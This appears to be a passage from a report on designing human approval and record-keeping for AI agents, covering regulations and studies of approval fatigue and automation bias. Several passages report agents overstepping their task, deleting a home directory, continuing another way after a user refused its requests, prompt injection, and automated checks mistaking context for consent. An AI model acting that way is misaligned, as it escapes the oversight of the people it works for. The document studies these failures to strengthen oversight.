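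Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, replace a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. A UK employer can usually let its agent reject applicants without a recruiter if the employer tells them about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and gives them access to a human on request. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health information. An employer with too few recruiters to review every rejection may do better to declare its rejections automated and offer these safeguards than to pay someone to approve the rejections without reviewing them.

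The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Law firms expected a final version later in the year, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* notes that a statutory code of practice must follow. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says that, in practice, a human is expected to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change the outcome. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

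The vagueness is a problem for a popular design in which people closely review only the cases where the model is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines two versions. One shows the reviewer a warning next to an uncertain prediction, and the other withholds the prediction so that the reviewer decides alone. In both, reviewers may approve the confident predictions without examining them, and the Act doesn't settle whether those decisions had meaningful involvement. The paper recommends logging the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and whether and why the human agreed. The reason for agreeing is especially valuable because most approval screens ask for a reason only when the reviewer refuses. The company then has no record of why a reviewer agreed to reject an applicant, which is the decision the applicant is most likely to challenge.

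### California's definition

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than either the GDPR or the UK Act. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A business stays outside these rules if a human reviewer meets all of the following conditions:

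- The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses that output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that can't meet them must notify people before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

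The regulations don't require a log entry for each review, but records can help show that each condition was met. Training records address the first, a log of the documents the reviewer opened helps with the second, and a written delegation of authority covers the third. The second condition is the hardest to meet. A recruiter who sees only the agent's score and summary has not analysed any other relevant information, no matter how long they spend on the review.

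### Signatures in the medicines industry

Drug makers face more mechanical rules. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997, sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Suppose an agent at a drug plant drafts a report on a batch that got too warm and proposes releasing the batch, and a quality manager then signs the report.

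Under section 11.50, the signed record must show the manager's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must also appear when the record is printed or displayed. Software approval buttons rarely state a meaning, and this omission matters more when an agent wrote the report. The manager's signature could then mean "I wrote this", "I read this" or "I authorize the release", and an investigator would treat the three very differently.

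Section 11.70 requires signatures to be linked to their records so that nobody can remove a signature or copy it onto another record by ordinary means. If an agent corrected a temperature in the report after the manager had signed, the manager's signature would be on a version they never saw. The audit trail required by section 11.10 should expose this, because it must automatically record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry.

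Each signature must belong to one individual, and the company must verify that person's identity beforehand. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. An agent therefore can't sign for the manager, and a manager who gives it a password to sign with breaks the rule. During one continuous session, the manager needs both components for the first signature but only one for each that follows. This was a sensible concession to people signing many forms, but when an agent produces forty reports in a morning, it also makes it quicker to sign them without review.

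Part 11 establishes who signed what and in which capacity, which most agent logs can't do. It doesn't require a record of what the manager examined or when the manager opened the report. Other rules cover the quality of the review, which records need a signature, and how long the company must keep them. Companies must usually keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires. Since 2003 the FDA has been lenient about some of Part 11's requirements, including those on audit trails, but not those on signatures.

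In the EU, Annex 11 to the guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerized systems. Under the 2011 version, an electronic signature should include the date and time and be permanently linked to its record. Only a Qualified Person, a specialist legally responsible for releasing medicines, may certify a batch, and the system must record who did. In July 2025 the European Commission published a much longer draft of Annex 11 and a first draft of Annex 22, on AI, and took comments until October.

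The consultation draft of Annex 22 would bar language models from critical manufacturing tasks, so the agent that proposes releasing a batch would not be allowed even with human approval. For less critical tasks, qualified staff would be responsible for checking that the output is suitable. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person reviews its output, it would have to keep records of that review and monitor the reviewer's performance as it would for any other manual process. Few rules require checks on whether a reviewer's performance declines over time. The final text may differ from the draft, so a drug maker should check the current version before designing a system around it.

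In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) compared Part 11, Annex 22 and a dozen or so other standards and guidelines with what agents do. They come mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and Nvidia, which have an interest in making agents acceptable to regulators. They found broad agreement on audit trails and data integrity, but few sources that define how to reconstruct an agent's path through planning, retrieval, tool calls and hand-offs. The signed report may comply fully even though nobody can tell which temperature readings the agent left out. Under their framework, companies assess an agent's risk before counting human review as a control, then test that review as part of the workflow.

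### Brokers and banks in the United States

US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, have to keep records that name people. Under Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the record of a customer's order must include its terms, the times of receipt and entry, the person responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order. If the customer entered the order electronically, a note saying so can replace the name of the person who entered it. The rule doesn't provide for a similar note when a firm's own AI agent enters the order. The safest approach is probably to name the employee on whose authority the agent acted and to record separately that software placed the order.

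Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep these order records for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Firms may store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite. Since 2023 they may instead keep an audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original.

Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, adds duties to review letters and emails and to keep evidence that identifies the reviewer, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. The commentary adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Although it predates today's agents, this rules out approval logs that count a page view as a review. The records must also identify the people who prepared and reviewed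 outgoing correspondence. When an agent drafts an email to a client, the reviewer is easy to name, but it is debatable who prepared the email.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human validation and approval or exceed their authority, and that their many steps can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. The report creates no new duties, but a firm that ignored it would still have to explain to an examiner how it supervises an agent under the existing rules.

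Banks have less guidance to follow. On 17 April 2026 the main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*). The regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

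Despite the exclusion, a conventional credit-scoring model presumably stays within the guidance when an agent calls it, and laws on lending and record-keeping apply whatever software a bank uses. The guidance is fairly lenient even for models in scope. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) notes that supervisors will criticize a bank only when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, not merely for departing from the guidance. SR 26-2 does not specify what a bank should record when a manager approves an agent's payment.

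### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. It covers organizations in any sector but is not binding so far. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: limiting the risks at the outset, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. For accountability, the framework advises organizations to define checkpoints that need human approval and to audit whether the oversight still works. Part 11 and the SEC's rules don't call for such an audit and largely accept a valid signature as proof of a human decision.

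On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), together with banks and technology firms, published a separate proposal for finance called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers an agent's authority, the checks on an action before it runs, and the records for reviewing and remedying outcomes that people did not intend. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that SAFR addresses when to activate human oversight and what to record for each decision.

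This order suits the €48,000 payment. A bank following it would ask whether the agent had authority to pay this supplier, then whether to refer the payment to a person because the account number had changed, and would keep evidence of both answers. But SAFR isn't regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses, and it doesn't predict future rules. A bank can use its structure but can't cite compliance with it as a defence.

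### The rules compared

The retention periods below are minimums for the records named.

| Rule | Who must be identified | What must be recorded | How long | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Expressly, only the people who verify remote biometric matches | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
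| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody by name, but the company must show that a competent person with authority took part | Degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment | No fixed period | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Nobody by name | No fixed fields for approvals | No fixed period | In force since 5 February 2026; ICO draft guidance dates from March |
| California's automated decision-making rules | Nobody by name | No fixed fields for approvals | No fixed period for approvals | In effect; existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
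| 21 CFR Part 11 | The signer | Printed name, date, time, meaning, link to the record, audit trail | As long as the underlying record | In force |
| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011 text) | The signer, and the Qualified Person who releases a batch | Date, time, permanent link to the record | For batch records, one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer | Draft revision published in July 2025 |
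| EU GMP Annex 22 (draft) | Staff responsible for checking the output | Human reviews that compensate for lighter testing | No separate period for reviews | Consultation closed in October 2025 |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | The person responsible for the account and whoever entered or accepted the order | Order terms, times and price | Three years for order records | In force |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | The reviewer and the person who prepared the message | Message, review date, action on significant issues | Three years for correspondence | In force; 2026 oversight report discusses agents |
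| SR 26-2 | Nobody for agents | Nothing for agents | No period for agents | Issued in April 2026; agents out of scope |
| IMDA's framework for agents | People accountable for the agent | Left to the organization | No binding period | Voluntary |
| SAFR | Not binding | Records for review, accountability and remedy | No binding period | Industry proposal, July 2026 |

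## Deciding which actions stop for a person

The law requires a person to approve a few actions, such as rejecting a job applicant or releasing a batch of medicine. The organization has to choose which of the agent's other actions wait for a sign-off. Stopping all of them can be unsafe, because people who answer hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them and approve the dangerous ones as quickly as the rest.

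### What happens when an agent asks too often

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that new sessions on most of its plans no longer ask the user about each action. An automated check called auto mode reviews the actions instead. Anthropic explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reporting that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the task plans Claude Code showed them.

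The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and if 99 in 100 were harmless, a careful user would approve 99 per cent of them. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because people may reject a plan simply because they would have designed the program differently. Still, users clearly do object when they have a view on the question.

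A better test of attention is a coding study that a research vendor ran for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

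The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and its testers worked in a test environment where a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Some may have assumed that nothing there could do any harm. Each saw only one swapped prompt, so the study can't show how often a particular careful person fails. A finance manager approving twenty payments a day with the company's money would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is harder to dismiss because, although it compares different testers, those who saw the dangerous command late had no less at stake than those who saw it early.

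Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as graded by a model. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in content that it reads. Anthropic still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs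 on.

Approval prompts miss some harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. A reviewer who didn't know this would have seen nothing wrong with the command.

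People post about disasters, not about the times an approval prompt prevented one, so these reports can't show how often approval works. They are more useful for judging consequences. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent were unrecoverable.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their own care in surveys.

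About 77 per cent of the same people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. Time pressure makes people check less. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing and shipping the result once it worked. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If the finance manager has clicked "yes" to forty payments, the software shouldn't treat that as permission to make the forty-first without asking.

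Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them careful, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action and let through 40 per cent of the excessive ones. For another group, an automated check cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and flagged all 7 excessive actions, yet people approved 46 per cent of those prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some of the "excessive" actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result suggests that an organization can't rely on fewer requests alone to ensure that people review each one properly.

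### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Deciding which actions stop for a person should start from what each action changes, not which tool it uses. A rule for the whole bank transfer tool treats a routine €90 payment the same as the €48,000 one. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in filters that search commands for dangerous words. An agent that can't use the usual delete command can still delete a file with a line of Python.

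For each kind of action, the organization needs to estimate how much harm a wrong one could do, and who could undo it, how quickly and at what cost. Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: run, run with notice, or wait for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses similar tiers. AWS sells tools that enforce its tiers, but the scheme works without them.

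People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. Programmers often rely on Git to keep old versions of their files, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git covers only selected files in the project and stores the history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Before an organization classes deletion as reversible because it has backups, it should test them by restoring a file.

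An agent may also need a person's approval to read credentials, medical files or bank records, even though reading changes nothing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But once an agent, or an attacker controlling it, has read a password, nobody can undo the disclosure.

The most useful place for a gate may be before the action that does the damage. In the invoice case, the risk began when someone changed the supplier's bank details. Requiring a phone call and a sign-off for that change on Monday would have protected Tuesday's €48,000 payment and every later payment to the supplier. A gate only on large payments would not stop a fraudster who kept the invoices small.

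Rules based on amounts also need to cover the total of related actions. Five payments of €9,600 to one account total €48,000, but each is under a €10,000 limit. Unclassified actions should wait for a person's sign-off until someone classifies them, or new tools will end up in the most lenient class by accident.

### Choosing how to handle each kind of action

Most actions fit one of five treatments. The limits and times in the table are invented.

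| Treatment | Suitable actions | Example for the payment agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Little harm, easy to undo | Match an invoice to a purchase order | A rule or an automated check |
| Notice with a cancellation window | Moderate harm, and someone can stop it in time | Pay €400 to an unchanged account after a two-hour hold | A rule, unless a person cancels |
| Plan or batch approval | Many similar actions | Release the weekly run of forty transfers to known accounts | A named person, for the items shown |
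| Individual sign-off | Serious harm, or hard to undo | Pay €48,000 to an account that changed yesterday | A named person |
| Prohibition | No approval should make it acceptable | Switch off the payment log | The organization, in advance |

A cancellation window works only if the software holds the action until the window closes or can fully undo it afterwards. If a transfer goes out immediately and can't be reversed, emailing the manager only reports it. The window also has to be open while someone is at work. If nobody cancels, the record should state whom the system notified and that no objection arrived. It shouldn't list the payment as approved, because nobody signed it off.

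Asking for approval of a plan or batch makes better use of the approver's attention, because they make one decision that is worth thinking about. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is an encouraging sign of this. But a plan often omits the details that would show one of its actions to be dangerous, so exceptions should need separate approval. For example, the manager can approve paying this week's matched invoices on condition that any payment to a changed account comes back as a separate request.

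Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that applies batch approval to files. The agent's changes stay in a holding area and don't reach the real files until the user reviews and commits them. The agent has to stop mid-task only for accesses that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the damage was still in the holding area, where the user could reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. A payment system can work similarly by letting the agent draft transfers that can't be sent until a person releases them.

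Some actions are too risky to leave to a tired person's approval and should be prohibited. Auto mode blocks actions such as sending code or passwords outside the organization, so users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves to do this. A prohibition should cover the outcome, not just one way of reaching it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Withholding access altogether is a stronger form of prohibition, and Willison is now focusing on it. A payment agent that has no password for the supplier file can't change the bank details in it, even if it receives an email with instructions to do so.

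Organizations should write these rules instead of leaving them to each user. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. This group's rate of blocking the agent's excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, people had approved 133 when prompted. A company whose policy is "ask" for almost everything still has to decide which actions need a person's approval.

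### How often to check a long task

Some tasks have no single dangerous step but can go wrong at any point. If the payment agent misreads a currency on the third invoice, it may repeat the mistake on the next thirty. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a mathematical problem, in which the goal is to minimize the time a person spends getting the whole task right.

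In their model, each step has a known probability of being correct, and one error spoils everything after it. Suppose the person last checked the work after step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(all correct) × best(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + best(m − 1)]

"Confirm" is the time the person takes to look at the result. If everything is correct, the task continues from step j, and best(j) is the shortest expected time from there. If not, the person looks through the steps to find the first error, at step m, and explains how to fix it. The agent then redoes the work from m to j, and the task continues from the last correct step. The sum (Σ) covers every step where the first error could be. A program works backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, and finds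 the best next check for each starting point.

In an example with invented numbers, two steps remain. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. If each step is 90 per cent reliable, a single check at the end takes about 20 seconds on average, and stopping after the first step takes 27. If each step is only 50 per cent reliable, the single check takes 96 seconds and stopping early takes 90. These figures leave out the time for explaining the fix, which is the same either way. Frequent checks therefore make more sense when agents are less reliable and rework is slower.

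Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The model's schedule of checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 per cent, compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. The benefit came mainly from catching early errors, which reduced the time by about 29 per cent. When errors came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent slower.

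The model counts only time, so it suits work that someone can redo, such as matching invoices, but not releasing the money. Under it, a very reliable agent could make an irreversible €48,000 transfer without a check. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting money and risk as well, and studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy. The model also assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will notice the error. In Anthropic's study most people didn't, and if checks often fail, a schedule that relies on them will look safer than it is.

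### A daily budget for approvals

An organization can work out whether its people have time for the sign-offs it plans to require. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent a median of 33 seconds on a detailed approval screen. If the manufacturer's agents produce 400 requests a day and each takes that long, the sign-offs will take about 3.7 hours a day.

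The real figure would probably be higher, because a few slow decisions can pull the average well above the median and the estimate includes no time to phone a supplier. Approvers may also lose concentration before they run out of time. At 33 seconds each, an approver reaches the fiftieth request after 27 minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after their fiftieth request. The threshold may differ for payments, since those tests used programming commands, but nobody should plan for one person to answer 400 requests in a row.

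Working backwards from the time people have makes more sense. Suppose the finance manager has half an hour a day for approvals. After sorting, 300 of the 400 actions run automatically and 60 run after a notice. Another 30 go into one batch, which takes five minutes to read. The last 10 need individual sign-offs at 33 seconds each, or five and a half minutes in all. Three five-minute phone calls bring the total to about 26 minutes, most of it for the payments that need the attention.

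When the volume doubles, the company can train another approver, slow the agent down or give it less to do. If it does none of these, the manager will make up the time by reading less, and the log will look the same. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue, and sending requests to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default when nobody answers. For a payment, the safe default is not to pay. A long queue is a good reason to review the sorting, but not to automate an action that would otherwise need a sign-off.

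### Loosening oversight in stages

A new agent has no track record, so an organization may want strict approval at first and less of it later. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician signs off on each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then spot-checks a weekly sample.

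If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 cases with no detected errors, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they noticed only half, the limit after 100 cases would be about 6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not occur in the first 500 cases. Utah can reasonably accept that uncertainty for acne creams, but a company releasing large payments might not.

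Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, counted by class of drug instead. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class before the system could act alone, after which physicians would review a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting by class is the better design, because good results with one kind of drug prove little about another. Similarly, a payment agent that has handled 500 domestic invoices without a mistake should still need sign-off on foreign ones.

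In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. A day later, the Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), citing required escalation to a physician and the patient's right to ask for human review. The consumer group Public Citizen objected more broadly to loosening human review in stages, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

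A weekly sample can reveal that the system is getting worse, but it can't protect a patient who was given the wrong prescription earlier that week. Loosening the sign-off requirement therefore suits actions where someone can correct a single error afterwards.

An organization that copies the method should decide before it starts when it will return to stricter review. The conditions should include a serious error, a new kind of case, and a replacement of the underlying model, since the results from the first 500 cases would then describe the old system. Each move to a looser stage is also an approval, probably a more consequential one than any single action it covers. Its record needs a named person, a date and the results that person relied on.

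### When an automated check approves

A person won't decide on most of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that can decide instead. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control. A language model classifier examines the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow something it should block. A fast first pass tends to block, and a slower second pass reconsiders the actions it flags.

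In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. At that rate, 400 harmless actions a day would produce one or two false alarms. The check also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for consent. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The 52 actions are a small sample, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 89 per cent from the tester study holds everywhere.

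When a classifier releases a payment that goes wrong, the organization that let it decide is answerable to outsiders, because the duties in laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR fall on companies and other bodies, not on their software. Inside the organization, the person who authorized the rule should be answerable. If the finance director decided that an automated check may release payments under €2,000 to unchanged accounts, the director answers for that decision, not the finance manager, who never saw the payment. The supplier of the check may share the blame if it didn't work as described, depending on the contract and the applicable law.

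Someone therefore has to choose which actions stop for a person, or the software's defaults may determine it. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the affected plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A company that had promised its customers human approval of every production change could have broken that promise without anyone deciding to. Any company that relies on sign-offs should have an administrator either fix the mode for the whole organization or turn auto mode off.

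When an automated check approves an action, the record must name the check as the decider, with its version, the rule it applied and the person who authorized that rule. Logging the approval under the user's account would falsely record a human decision. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't prove that its human review was real, and a log that mixes the two kinds of approval makes that harder to prove. Mixing them also distorts the refusal rate. Suppose a check approves 390 actions in a day, and a manager examines 10 others and refuses 2. The manager's refusal rate is 20 per cent, which suggests that the manager is reading the requests. If all 400 decisions are logged under the manager's name, the rate drops to 0.5 per cent, which looks like rubber-stamping.

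People sometimes approve an action that the check has stopped, as they did in Yan's study for nearly half of the excessive actions. In that case the person made the decision, and the record should keep the check's warning next to the approver's name. If the €48,000 is lost, the manufacturer will want to know whether the check missed the changed account or flagged it and the manager paid anyway.

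## Choosing approvers and their working conditions

An approval gate stops a bad payment only if the approver notices that it is bad. Psychologists studied how well people check machines long before language models existed, at first mostly in aviation and later in medicine. They found that competent people miss a machine's errors in fairly predictable ways, and that some obvious remedies, including a second signature, help less than most organizations assume.

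### How people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the finance manager might never look at the supplier's bank details because the payment agent's request doesn't mention that they changed on Monday. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. The manager would make this error by believing the agent's note "bank details verified" when the supplier's file contains no record of a phone call.

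*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes a founding experiment on both. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka's team warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average.

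Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. A company that adds an agent may likewise make fewer mistakes in total but be less likely to catch the ones the agent makes.

Skitka then tested whether people ignore contrary evidence or never look at it. In three further studies, students read about an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear plant whose computer and gauges disagreed, and were told how reliable each was. With both readings in front of them, the students showed no general preference for the computer. The students in the simulator had therefore probably not looked at the gauges. This explanation is the more hopeful one, because an organization can make people more likely to look. However, choosing on paper is easier than flying, and the students in these studies had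 nothing else to do at the same time.

Approvers are likely to miss much more when they are busy with other work. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments on complacency, or monitoring an automated process less than one should, and found it mainly where other tasks compete for the person's attention. In one of these experiments, people who had other flight tasks to do caught only about a third of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four in five when its reliability kept changing. The review also found complacency among experts, and practice alone didn't eliminate it. A finance manager who answers approval requests between phone calls at the end of the month is in much the same position as the people in that experiment.

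Anchoring is a separate problem that affects approvers who do look at what they are approving. Someone who sees a proposed answer before forming their own tends to start from it and adjust too little. Approvers nearly always see the agent's answer first, because their job is to judge it.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop searching sooner. If a payment agent makes one serious mistake in every thousand payments, a manager who signs off ten payments a day will be shown about two a year. Improving the agent reduces the number of bad payments but probably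 also makes the manager less likely to catch each one.

### Doctors and recruiters with AI

Professionals do better than students in some of these studies, though not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These figures show how far a wrong suggestion can pull someone who would usually have got the answer right, but they don't predict the harm in a real clinic, because few hospitals would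 buy a product that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) reduced the anchoring problem by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before seeing the AI's answers and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their revisions helped on average.

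Physicians resisted the AI's wrong advice less often when its citations seemed to support it. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one did. These groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may simply have been harder. But an approver who sees a payment request with an invoice, a purchase order and a delivery note attached could be in a similar position, because all three documents may be genuine without showing whose bank account it is.

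*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate of bias among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers counted how often the estimates crossed a threshold of 25 per cent. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, and good advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate was higher among assessments where the advice was wrong.

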